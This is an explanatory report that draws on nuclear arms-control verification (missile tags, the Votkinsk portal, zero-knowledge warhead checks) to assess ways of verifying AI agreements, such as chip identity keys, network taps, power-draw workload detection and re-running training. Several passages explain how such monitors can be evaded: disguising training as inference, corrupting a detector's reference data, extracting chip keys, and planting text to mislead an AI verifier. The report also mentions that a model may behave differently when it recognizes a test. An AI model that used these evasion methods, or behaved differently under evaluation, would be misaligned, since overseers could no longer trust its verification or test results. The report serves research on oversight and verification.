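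The instruments also need protection, because they stay in the host's building for months. To monitor idle chemical weapons plants, Sandia put ordinary temperature and pressure sensors inside a box that detects opening, tilting and shaking, as well as unusual magnetic fields or radiation. By March 1989 its engineers had finished the design but had not tested it in the field.

### Tags for missiles

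The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated entire classes of missile, so any missile of a banned class was a violation. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in July 1991, instead allowed each side a certain number, so an inspector who found a missile had to know whether it was one of those permitted. The two sides could not rely on satellites to count mobile missiles, which might move before the count was finished. If every permitted missile carried a unique tag, any missile without a valid tag would be illegal, and inspectors would never need to see them all at once.

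*Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (Tolk, 1992) describes Sandia's reflective-particle tag. Someone paints a patch of clear plastic mixed with crystals of a shiny iron mineral onto the missile, and the crystals set at random positions and angles. A reader lights the patch from several directions and records the bright points, which form a different pattern for each direction. A computer then compares these images with those taken when the tag was new. The plastic also acts as the glue and should break into small pieces if anyone tries to peel it off.

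The design follows from principles that Tolk credits to his colleague Don Bauder. Anyone with the same technology can copy a pattern made to a specification, and anyone can copy a flat pattern, however complicated. The hardest pattern to copy is a random one in more than two dimensions. A forger would have to place thousands of crystals at the right positions and angles. The tag also contains no secret, so studying it would not be enough to copy it.

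US officials demonstrated the system to the Soviet delegation in 1989. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann 1994), the contractor's account of the program, reports that ten industrial prototypes followed and that the Defense Nuclear Agency archived them. *US START TID Development Program* (Fuller 2006) puts the cost of the whole tagging effort at $30 million over six years. START instead used identifiers that the missile's owner supplied and applied. Fuller, who managed the Department of Energy's part of the work from 1990 to 1992, did not know why the tags were not adopted. He thought it plausible that one or both governments found them too complicated or too intrusive, or that the reason was political convenience.

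Owners may object to any device fixed to a sensitive object. For warheads, Deland, Glaser and colleagues have revisited the Buddy Tag, a Sandia idea from the early 1990s in which the owner keeps the tag separate from the item. The owner receives one tag for each permitted item. When a site is inspected, the owner must be able to produce a tag there for every item found. This limits the number of warheads without anyone touching them.

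### The gate at Votkinsk

Inspectors can also count missiles as they leave the factory. Sandia's engineers looked for a part too large to hide and chose the first-stage rocket motor, which could be 2 m across, 9 m long and as heavy as 30,000 kg. In 1986, after an urgent request from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, they built a full-scale demonstration gate in Albuquerque in three months. Infrared beams measured each vehicle and a scale in the road weighed it. A vehicle too small or too light to carry a motor could leave without stopping, but any other vehicle had to turn back or submit to inspection. The system was not designed to detect people on foot.

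The INF Treaty put the idea into practice. It took effect on June 1, 1988, and on July 2 the first 24 American inspectors arrived at the missile plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 km east of Moscow, while 21 Soviet inspectors went to a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. According to the history *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant.

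Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. Their second stages differed in length, at 2.87 m for the SS-20 and 3.07 m for the SS-25. The treaty therefore let inspectors weigh and measure railcars and scan the missile inside its canister. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister to have opened.

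Opening canisters alone would have been a weak check. If the plant shipped 50 missiles in a year and one was banned, the inspectors would have had a 16% chance of opening its canister. If three were banned, they would have had a 41% chance of finding at least one. The scanner mattered because it could examine every railcar, but it wasn't in operation until March 1990, nearly two years after the inspectors arrived. Earlier that month, Soviet officials had sent out missile railcars without letting the Americans scan them. The US Secretary of State protested, and specialists from both countries spent five days at the plant working out procedures. The Los Angeles Times (1989) had reported that American officials thought they had sometimes engaged in technological "overkill", with complex instruments causing delays.

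Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on May 31, 2001, according to DTRA, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until December 4, 2009, the day before START expired (RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009)). They had given the United States a good count of Russia's mobile missiles, but Russia wanted them to leave (Brookings' *The End of START*). The next treaty, New START, required only a notice within 48 hours when a missile left a plant, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Still, a rival had tolerated resident inspectors at a missile plant for over two decades, probably in part because they never went inside.

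### The devices proposed for AI

Most of the devices that researchers propose for AI have a counterpart in this history. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes chip features, network monitors and power sensors among its six layers of verification. In August 2026 the think tank IFP judged that no AI verification technology was mature. The most concrete work on network monitoring comes from the hardware firm Amodo, which gives its own account of it in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

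| Device | What it would show | Nearest nuclear counterpart | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity key in the chip | Which chip is answering | Electronic missile tag | Commercial chips have security features of this kind, but they may not withstand a state that owns the chip |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Whether anyone has opened a server | Seal, protected sensor box | Design; Baker and colleagues listed a suitable server enclosure as an open problem |
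| Network tap | What data pass between chips | Inspection at the gate | Prototype in development on one rack of chips |
| Power meter | How hard the chips are working | Scale at the gate | Meters exist; inferring the workload from them is still research |
| Location check | Roughly where the chip is | None | Proposal; it needs a well-protected identity key |

An identity key is a secret number stored in the chip. The verifier sends a random message, the chip uses the key to sign it, and the verifier checks the signature against a public record. Livermore had a similar idea for missiles around 1990, a small chip that would combine a unique identity, encryption and tamper detection, but it had not gone into production when Hill and colleagues reviewed it. Sandia's engineers knew in 1989 that an adversary might intercept an electronic tag's secret or move the tag to an illegal missile. Building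 the identity into the AI chip largely prevents an adversary from moving it to another chip, but the secret could still be intercepted.

Scher and Thiergart describe a location check that measures how quickly a chip responds to servers in known locations. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If the signed response comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 km away, because the signal had to travel there and back. Congestion can delay a response but nothing can make it arrive early, so only a fast response is strong evidence of where the chip is. However, if someone extracts the chip's signing key, another computer near the server can respond in the chip's place.

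A power meter gives similarly one-sided evidence. A rack that draws little power cannot be doing much computation, just as a truck that weighed too little could not be carrying a rocket motor. High power use is harder to interpret, because it could come from customers' queries or a secret training run. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to identify workloads from power use alone if a state were trying to disguise them.

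A network tap sits on the cables between chips and copies the data that pass, so that a monitor can check whether they match the declared work. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connection itself, which is closer to the monitoring at Votkinsk. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal links but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry answers to users, which are short, but training across many such groups would require them to exchange far more data.

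For example, a group that wrote 10,000 words a second would send about 60 kilobytes a second. If the groups were training a model with 500 billion adjustable numbers, and each update took one byte per number, one exchange over a link of that speed would take about 96 days. Compression and better distributed training could reduce this considerably, and images or video would need a faster link. The monitor could still check the link's physical limit without reading the traffic.

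### Many chips, constant repairs and an owner on site

The INF Treaty covered 1,752 Soviet and 689 American missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. If reading a tag took five minutes, one inspector could read a tag on every missile in about 200 hours. A single site with 100,000 chips would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and the inspector would have to open every server. Identity keys avoid this work because chips can respond over a network.

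Seals would be more practical on racks than on chips. If a rack holds 72 chips, the site has about 1,400 racks, fewer than the Soviet missiles under the treaty. But technicians would have to break the seals to make repairs. If 5% of the chips failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day across the site, and only about 2.5% of the racks would go a whole year without a replacement. Inspectors would find broken seals on almost every rack, nearly all for innocent reasons. Even with a failure rate of 1%, technicians would open about half the racks each year.

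Inspectors could stay on site, as they did at Votkinsk. A resident team of 30 could probably attend 14 repairs a day and check the key of each chip that went in or came out. But the team would be working among the machines, and the INF Treaty did not give inspectors that kind of access. Watching only the gate would work less well for chips than for missiles, because a person can carry a chip out in a bag.

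Heat makes an enclosure for servers harder to build. A sealed container of plutonium needs no cooling pipes, but a server turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, which must be removed. If a rack draws 100 kilowatts and the cooling water warms by 10°C, about 2.4 liters must flow through it every second. The enclosure would need openings for water, power and data, and its designers would have to protect each one. Sandia could treat a temperature change at an idle plant as a sign of tampering, but these designers could not, because a server's temperature varies with its workload.

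The owner's year-round access is the one difficulty that the laboratories have already faced directly. Fuller's colleagues assumed a treaty partner with an unlimited budget, great skill and full knowledge of how the tag worked, and no permanent inspectors on site. Tolk thought that an adversary might spend several million dollars to copy a single tag. A government that wanted to hide a training run would have similar resources. Unlike a particle tag, an identity key could be copied at almost no cost by anyone who extracted it. This doesn't rule out electronic devices, which Fuller personally ranked among the most secure approaches, but they must prevent an adversary from extracting the key.

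Scher and Thiergart describe a proposed enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. They estimated in 2024 that one version of such a system could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years. A failed missile tag would have caused a dispute but left the missile intact, whereas a false alarm in this enclosure would destroy the chip. That would be very expensive for the operator, since IFP reports that an advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

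The laboratories' seals may be most useful on the monitoring equipment. Tolk's paper proposes particle tags for checking that nobody has replaced a seal or a secure container, and Fuller lists the protection of inspection equipment among the later uses of the START research. With one network tap per rack, inspectors would have about 1,400 devices to seal at the example site. The taps would need much less cooling than the servers, and technicians would have less reason to open them. Inspectors would also have to confirm that no cable bypassed a tap, just as they had to patrol the perimeter at Votkinsk for the gate to be useful.

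### Testing devices by attacking them

In 1988 or 1989, Livermore staff working quietly for the military's Joint Staff defeated the first version of Sandia's tag in its first serious test. The Department of Energy then expanded the program and set up an advisory group of seven laboratories. Typically, one laboratory developed a device and another tried to defeat it. For example, Idaho's national laboratory attacked a fiber-optic seal from Sandia, and Argonne attacked an ultrasonic tag from Pacific Northwest.

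A tag passed only if the attackers could find no way to counterfeit it or to remove it without damaging the missile. The group found at first that no commercial device met its needs, and in the end only an improved particle tag and the ultrasonic tag passed. Fuller also mentions, without details, sensitivities about devices already in service. The attackers' methods were mostly secret.

A device can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. The ultrasonic tag identified a missile by the random structure of its casing. In tests by Hill and colleagues, it very rarely confused two missiles, but it rejected genuine ones more often than the testers wanted, partly because the scanner had to return to almost exactly the same position. Fuller counts the tag as ready for deployment, but Hill and colleagues report that the Defense Nuclear Agency never developed an industrial version. If a tag reader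 wrongly rejected one genuine item in a thousand, inspectors would get about two false alarms among 1,752 missiles and 100 among 100,000 chips.

This method of testing could transfer to AI with little change, because it depends on having an independent, well-funded attacker, not on anything nuclear. According to Amodo, the startup Lucid Computing is already running a test site with racks of Nvidia H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. IFP proposes a larger contest in which teams would run real AI workloads on small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else had cheated.

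Publishing failures would let other governments judge a device, which the secrecy of the START tests prevented, but it would also help anyone who wanted to defeat it. Either way, a device that passes has withstood only the people, money and time the testers had, and a government with chips in its own buildings would have more of all three. The work also takes years. The START program began with a contract in the mid-1980s, and its two surviving tags were approved only in 1991–92, as the treaty was being settled without them. IFP counted barely 50 people in the world working on technical AI verification in 2026, even on an optimistic measure.

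## Confirming a claim without learning the secret

A network tap that worked perfectly would still be hard to accept, because the data it copied could include the model, the training material and customers' questions, which no government would want a rival to have. Warhead inspectors face the same conflict. They can confirm that an object is a warhead only by measuring it, and good measurements also reveal its design. Daley argues that disclosure and doubt reinforce each other, and the laboratories have spent decades looking for measurements that limit both.

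Treaties have mostly avoided this problem by not counting warheads directly. *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Yan and Glaser, 2015) explains that the United States and Russia relied mainly on counting delivery vehicles, such as missiles, and inferred the number of warheads from them. INF Treaty inspectors also measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish SS-20 missiles from SS-25s, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). But if a treaty limited the total number of warheads, including those in storage, inspectors would have to examine warheads one by one.

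### Attributes, templates and information barriers

The simplest approach is to check attributes, which are properties that any warhead under the treaty should have. Inspectors might check whether a closed container holds plutonium, and whether the plutonium exceeds an agreed minimum mass. They can do both with a detector outside the container, because plutonium emits neutrons and gamma rays of characteristic energies.

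The minimum is hard to set. If it is 500 g, the host (the country that owns the warheads) could present a container with 600 g of scrap plutonium and keep the real warhead. If it is close to the mass in a real warhead, it reveals part of the design. The inspectors also can't be allowed to choose a new minimum for each measurement, because ten yes-or-no answers could then locate any mass between 0 and 8 kg to within 8 g.

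A template is a recording from an item that both sides accept as genuine, and inspectors compare later items with it. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a Sandia system that sorts gamma rays into only 16 energy ranges and compares the total in each range with the template. Staff at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles warheads, have used an earlier version since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in containers.

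A template is harder to fool than a minimum-mass test, but it works only if the item used to make it is genuine. If the host supplied a fake at the start, every later fake of the same design would match. One solution is for inspectors to pick the reference warhead from a missile on active duty, since a government is unlikely to put fakes on the missiles it relies on for deterrence.

Even 16 numbers may be secret, so the inspector can't see them. An information barrier makes the measurement, analyzes it inside a closed box and shows only whether the item passed. The inspector needs to be sure that the box contains no hidden switch that makes it report a pass, and the host needs to be sure that it doesn't store or transmit what it measured. Each side would therefore like to build the box itself rather than let the other do it. Once the box has measured a warhead, the host also has good reason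 not to let the inspector take the box apart.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) write in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that these systems are open to electronic tampering and snooping, and that trusted versions have been difficult to build. One response is to collect less data. Padilla, Valencia and Tanguay (2019) describe a Sandia technique that weights each gamma-ray pulse as it arrives and uses a single number to confirm that weapons-usable material is present. The instrument never stores the spectrum, so the barrier has less to protect.

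### Zero-knowledge warhead confirmation

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed keeping the secret out of the instrument. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the method with marbles and buckets. Suppose the host has two cups of 37 marbles each, and wants to show that they hold the same number without revealing it. Out of the inspector's sight, the host puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, and counts 100 marbles in each bucket. The inspector can't work out from this how many marbles were in the cups, because the two sides agreed on 100 in advance.

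If the second cup held only 30 marbles, the host could put 70 in one bucket and hope that the inspector paired it with that cup. Half the time the inspector would choose the other pairing and count 107 and 93. If the host prepared fresh buckets each time, the chance of passing five rounds would be about 3%.

In the warhead version, a beam of neutrons passes through the object to a row of detectors, and dense parts block more of the beam. The host exposes the detectors beforehand to the complement of the image that a genuine warhead would make, so a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same agreed total. Random variation in the totals is also the same as with no object in the beam, so it carries no information. The detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons turn droplets into bubbles, so there are no electronics to tamper with.

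Philippe and colleagues tested the idea on two-inch cubes of steel and aluminum instead of a warhead. They used seven detectors with an agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles each. When an item matched the reference, the totals varied no more than chance would produce. Three of the four fakes they tried gave discrepancies that chance would practically never produce. One had the pattern reversed, one had a steel cube added and one had a steel cube removed.

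In the fourth fake, an aluminum cube replaced a steel one, and chance alone would produce a discrepancy that large about 1.3% of the time. An inspector who accepted a 5% false-alarm rate would have rejected this fake, but one who insisted on 1%, the rate the IAEA prefers in accountancy, would have passed it, though repeated tests would help detect it.

They also calculated the chance that a cheating host would go undetected. Suppose the host presents nine fakes and one genuine reference, with nine sets of detectors prepared for the fakes and one for the reference. The inspector has a 10% chance of using the right set for the reference, in which case the cheating goes undetected. If a wrong pairing also goes unnoticed 10% of the time, the total chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A second independent round would reduce it to under 4%.

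Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia reviewed the 2014 proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* and found that the analogy with cryptography soon breaks down. The test shows only that the items match, so they could all be empty containers. Inspectors therefore need a reference warhead they trust, and they must keep track of it between inspections because it has to be present at each comparison. Repeating the test thousands of times, as cryptographers can, would also be impractical because a neutron measurement might take tens of minutes to hours.

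A failed test also reveals part of the secret, even if the host is honest. If the object is slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges show up in the result. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the detectors show the whole preloaded pattern, from which the inspector could work out the image. The reviewers thought the most valuable part of the method was letting the inspector choose at the last minute which detectors to use on which object. This step works with any kind of detector.

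Later experiments addressed a gap in the first, which used a single neutron energy and no nuclear material. A host might replace weapons-grade uranium with ordinary uranium of the same shape, so the method needs to detect isotopes as well as geometry. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports an experiment with gamma rays that particular isotopes absorb and re-emit. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reports one with neutrons at energies that particular isotopes absorb strongly. The host places a filter of secret composition in the beam, so the inspectors can infer at most the combined mass and isotopes of the object and the filter. The neutron experiment used a large facility and also depends on a trusted reference.

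### What the steel around a warhead shows

Sandia has tried to confirm warheads without examining their secret parts. Most components of a nuclear weapon are ordinary brackets, screws and electronics, and neutrons from the nuclear material slowly make some of them radioactive. *Non-nuclear Component Signatures for Warhead Dismantlement Confirmation* (Marleau, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) examines whether inspectors could use this radioactivity after dismantlement to confirm that a part came from a real warhead.

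The activity of a radioactive isotope in the steel is

A = Nσφ(1 − e^(−λt)) e^(−λw)

N is the number of atoms that can turn into the isotope, σ is how readily they capture neutrons, φ is the strength of the neutron flow, λ is the isotope's decay rate, t is the time the steel spent in the warhead and w is the time since its removal. Inspectors could learn something about the weapon from φ, but it cancels if they measure two isotopes in the same piece of steel and divide one activity by the other. They then need to know only the composition of the steel, not where the part sat in the warhead.

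The ratio depends on time because the isotopes build up at different speeds. Manganese-54 has a half-life of 312 days, and cobalt-60 has one of 5.3 years. The equation gives these shares of the maximum activity for a part measured on removal:

| Time in the warhead | Manganese-54 | Cobalt-60 | Manganese share divided by cobalt share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 56% | 12% | 4.5 |
| 10 years | 100% | 73% | 1.4 |
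| 30 years | 100% | 98% | 1.0 |

A host could not reproduce the ten-year ratio by exposing new steel to a stronger source for a year, because a stronger source raises both activities by the same factor. The ratio levels off with time, so it can't distinguish 30 years from 40. Sandia's team calculated that it would give an estimate of exposure time up to about 18 years and only a minimum after that.

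To check their models, the researchers placed three 120 g stainless steel disks around a neutron source for about seven months and measured the gamma rays roughly every four weeks. After 137 days, the ratios for one disk gave an exposure time that matched the true one within the uncertainty. Individual isotopes matched less well. For the same disk, one simulation predicted about twice as much cobalt-58, relative to the other isotopes, as the team measured. The researchers had not fully characterized their detector and expected better results once they had.

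They then measured a steel bracket recently removed from a real weapon. They detected manganese-54, cobalt-58 and cobalt-60, corrected for the known dismantlement date, and concluded that the bracket had spent at least a decade near nuclear material. Their two ways of analyzing the data gave manganese-to-cobalt-60 ratios of 0.10 and 0.28, so the result, which comes from only one bracket, supports a minimum age but not a precise one.

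After consulting Pantex staff, the team suggested giving the treaty partner whole screws and brackets, or shredding sensitive parts until nobody could infer their shape, which wouldn't destroy the evidence. Sandia's *Confirming dismantlement of nuclear warheads while protecting sensitive information* (2025) reports plans for measurements at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, and a proposal for work at Pantex.

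The method shows that a piece of steel spent years near a neutron source, which does not prove that a warhead was dismantled. A host could prepare decoys by leaving steel near such a source for years. One warhead also yields many brackets, so inspectors would need seals and records to link parts to a particular warhead. They could not tell from the steel where the plutonium went.

### Distinguishability and integration

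All these methods depend on a warhead having physical properties that last. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how two ways in which technologies differ affect arms control. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. The second is integration, or how widely and deeply military organizations and the civilian economy use the technology. If the uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors need better intelligence or more intrusive access. If the technology is also highly integrated, that access exposes many things unrelated to the agreement.

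| Technology | Can an observer identify the prohibited use? | Does civilian industry share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Usually, even from a satellite | Hardly at all |
| Uranium enrichment plant | Yes, by measuring the product | Yes, mainly to fuel power reactors |
| Fermenter | With difficulty | Widely |
| Data center | Not from the building or the chips | Very widely |

A commentary in War on the Rocks draws on Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain valuable commercial processes. The commentary cites this as one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing verification system, along with political disputes over confidentiality, biodefense and export controls.

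Enrichment plants are easier to verify than AI chips, although the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. Reactor fuel is typically 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons material is usually around 90%, and an inspector can measure the percentage in a sample after the centrifuges have stopped. But a chip that has trained a forbidden model is physically the same as one that has answered customers' questions, and the records or measurements that would distinguish them may expose the owner's work.

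### Re-running declared work

The closest AI counterpart to template matching is to repeat part of a computation and check whether the result is the same. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version called proof-of-learning. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's state and records which data the chips process next. An inspector later picks an interval between two saves, loads the first saved state, repeats the training and checks whether the result matches the second.

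The developer can give the inspector a hash of each saved state instead of the state itself. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters the file. After the developer has committed to the hashes, the inspector chooses an interval at random, just as the detectors are chosen late in the warhead protocol. The re-run takes place in a data center that both sides trust, and its only output is "match" or "no match."

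As in accounting, a small random sample can be enough. In the reference case, re-running 1% of a run at the 10^26 threshold would take 10^24 operations. If the original run used 32,000 chips for 90 days, 320 of the same chips could re-run the sample in 90 days, provided they had enough memory for the model.

Matching results exactly is hard. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits, and thousands of chips may not add in the same order twice. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) cites documentation that even different releases of an operating system can give slightly different results for the same mathematical function. If inspectors had to allow for small differences, a cheat could hide some changes within the tolerance. Inspectors also couldn't use hashes to compare the results, because two almost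 identical files have unrelated hashes.

The trusted data center is also a serious obstacle, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge. It would be an exceptional target for spies because it would hold both countries' models and training data. Confidential computing is one of two ways to reduce dependence on it. This method builds an information barrier into the processor, which keeps the program and data encrypted while it works and signs a statement of which program is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model this way and publishes a checkable list of the approved software. Confidential computing protects customers and model owners in the cloud, but like the identity keys in chips, it may not withstand a government that owns the hardware. Each government would also have to trust the chip's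 designer, which for China might mean trusting an American company.

Cryptographic proof is the other possibility, and it would not require anyone to trust the chip. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports proofs that take milliseconds instead of minutes. They show only that a server did not substitute a model with substantially different behavior, and they cover inference but not training, which requires far more computation. The paper also offers a procedure for two servers that disagree, which finds the correct answer if at least one is honest. That is a reasonable assumption for rival governments, which are unlikely to collude, but both servers would need to run the model that its owner wants to keep secret.

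A successful re-run shows that the declared work was real, but not that the chips did nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how a cluster's operator could prove that it ran no undeclared work. It proposes fingerprinting all data that enter and leave the cluster, and leaves aside whether the declared work is lawful.

### Recognizing a workload from its power draw

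Inspectors could also monitor the chips from outside without reading any data. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. Training is recognizable because power dips at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's numbers and is limited by memory speed.

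Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They trained the detector on three disguises and tested it on the fourth, holding out each in turn. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. It caught only 48 to 88% under the hardest one, in which the chip mostly ran inference and occasionally updated a small set of added numbers. An extra rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%, so a hidden run would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours, which would be harder to hide in the accounts.

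These figures apply only to disguises that the researchers thought of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector closer to a warhead template, which learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 with a small model. The detector found all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

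One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data to give a reliable rate, but at that rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could reduce the number by counting only alarms that occur on thousands of chips at once. A large training run would involve many chips, and unrelated false alarms would rarely coincide, though neither experiment tested a cluster.

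Kimpson's detector has the same weakness as warhead templates, because the operator may corrupt the reference. The detector's alarm level came from 340 five-second recordings of declared work, about 28 minutes. When Kimpson added 18 recordings of training to that set, or 90 seconds, the detector missed every recording in one test where training ran hidden alongside inference. An inspector who checked the detector by running ordinary training would see no fault, because it still flagged more than 99% of that training. A warhead inspector can at least take a reference from a deployed missile. An AI inspector would have to control the chips during the recording, or make the reference on trusted hardware and hope that it also works on the operator's chips.

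Measuring power can also expose the owner's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers recovered the structure of AI models, and sometimes their internal numbers, from physical signals. Their own detector lost little accuracy when they kept only one in every 256 measurements. An agreement could therefore require a slow probe and a sealed device that reduced each recording to a few numbers and then a verdict. Kimpson's detector used 25 numbers for every five seconds, close to the 16 in Sandia's warhead system. Separate tests are needed to determine how much a rival could still learn from the slower signal.

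### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these techniques with human sources in a six-layer scheme. They divide the problem into four tasks: confirming that declared models and outputs came from the declared work, confirming that the models have the required properties, accounting for all work at known data centers, and ruling out hidden data centers. A full version of each layer would cover all four tasks, so the failure of one layer would not defeat the whole system. The scheme draws on 18 expert interviews and applies to work that uses thousands of advanced chips over several months.

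| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Readiness and needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Protected logs of what each chip ran | Some versions are common; chipmakers would need to adopt open, heavily tested designs |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, compared with the declared work | Needs suitable taps, analysis software and small trusted clusters |
| Power and other sensors, with re-runs | Whether declared work adds up to the total | Needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, better estimates of chip efficiency and tests for data designed to fool a re-run |
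| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Could start soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could start soon; depends on whether staff can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Intercepts, informants and other sources | Exists already; other governments cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three layers until the missing technology advances substantially. They want research funding, pilot programs and attempts by hostile testers to defeat the designs. The 2026 power experiments are early steps towards the third layer.

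The layers may be less independent than the scheme suggests. Network taps and power sensors both rely on a trusted cluster to analyze sensitive data, so a government that compromised the cluster could undermine both. The human layers are also weaker in countries where speaking to foreign inspectors is more dangerous.

Most current proposals for international AI agreements rely on human inspectors. Of the eight sets of proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, seven include on-site inspectors, four include checks built into chips, and three include re-running declared work.

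The instruments that the nuclear laboratories developed to confirm warheads cannot verify AI agreements, because radiation from a data center reveals nothing about its workload. The same design principles still apply. An inspection should measure as little as possible, answer a question agreed in advance, let the inspector make choices at the last moment, and report only the answer. Zero-knowledge proofs are easier to apply to AI than to warheads because they were invented to prove things about computations, and the warhead researchers had to find a physical equivalent. But the proofs can only confirm the computation that the owner presents. Showing that a particular chip performed that computation and nothing else still requires physical verification.

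### Confirming tests and safety practices

When an inspector checks a developer's promise to test models before release, the developer wants to keep the model secret, and the inspector wants to keep the test questions secret because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a protected processor that accepts only software both sides have approved. The developer would first commit to a hash of the model, and the inspector would then choose the questions. The processor would report the score without revealing the model or the questions.

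Inspectors could later compare the hash with that of the model serving customers. The public's use of that model is evidence that it is the real one, much as deployment on a missile is evidence that a warhead is real. But developers often update their models, and even a tiny change gives a new hash, so the parties would have to agree on which changes require a new test.

This procedure could confirm that a particular model scored 12% on a particular test, but not that a model with that score is safe. Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest, argue that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful behavior before it happens. A test may miss a dangerous ability, or the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Scher and Thiergart likewise call the science of evaluation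 immature, and say that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if the security problems are solved.

Some commitments, such as a promise to keep a certain kind of data out of training, are too complex for a fixed test. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system that both sides trust could examine the code and records and report only its conclusion. It could read far more than a human team, and the parties could delete it afterwards so that it could not reveal what it had read.

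It would also be an information barrier that nobody fully understands. The country that built it could have given it a hidden bias, and the host could plant text in the files to mislead it. If the parties deleted the evidence along with the system, nobody could check a disputed answer. The parties could test the system beforehand by planting known violations, much as Kimpson used known training to check his detector. They would also have to settle its questions in advance, for the same reason that a warhead inspector can't keep changing the mass threshold. Scher and Thiergart say the idea depends on favorable developments in AI.

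Promises about how a company behaves are harder still to verify. A developer might promise to delay a release if its safety staff object, or to let them report concerns without punishment. Inspectors could confirm that a safety report existed on a certain date, because a file can be hashed. To learn whether managers had pressed the staff to soften it, they would need interviews and whistleblowers, and the people they interviewed might have reason to fear their own government.

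## Finding facilities that were never declared

Seals, network taps and zero-knowledge measurements examine things their owner has agreed to show. In the reference case, both governments could accurately describe every data center on their lists and pass every check while one of them trained a model in a building it had left off its list. Nuclear inspectors met this problem in Iraq, and the tools they adopted afterwards depend partly on a property of uranium that computation lacks.

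### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex that inspectors had visited for years but where they had seen only the buildings Iraq declared.

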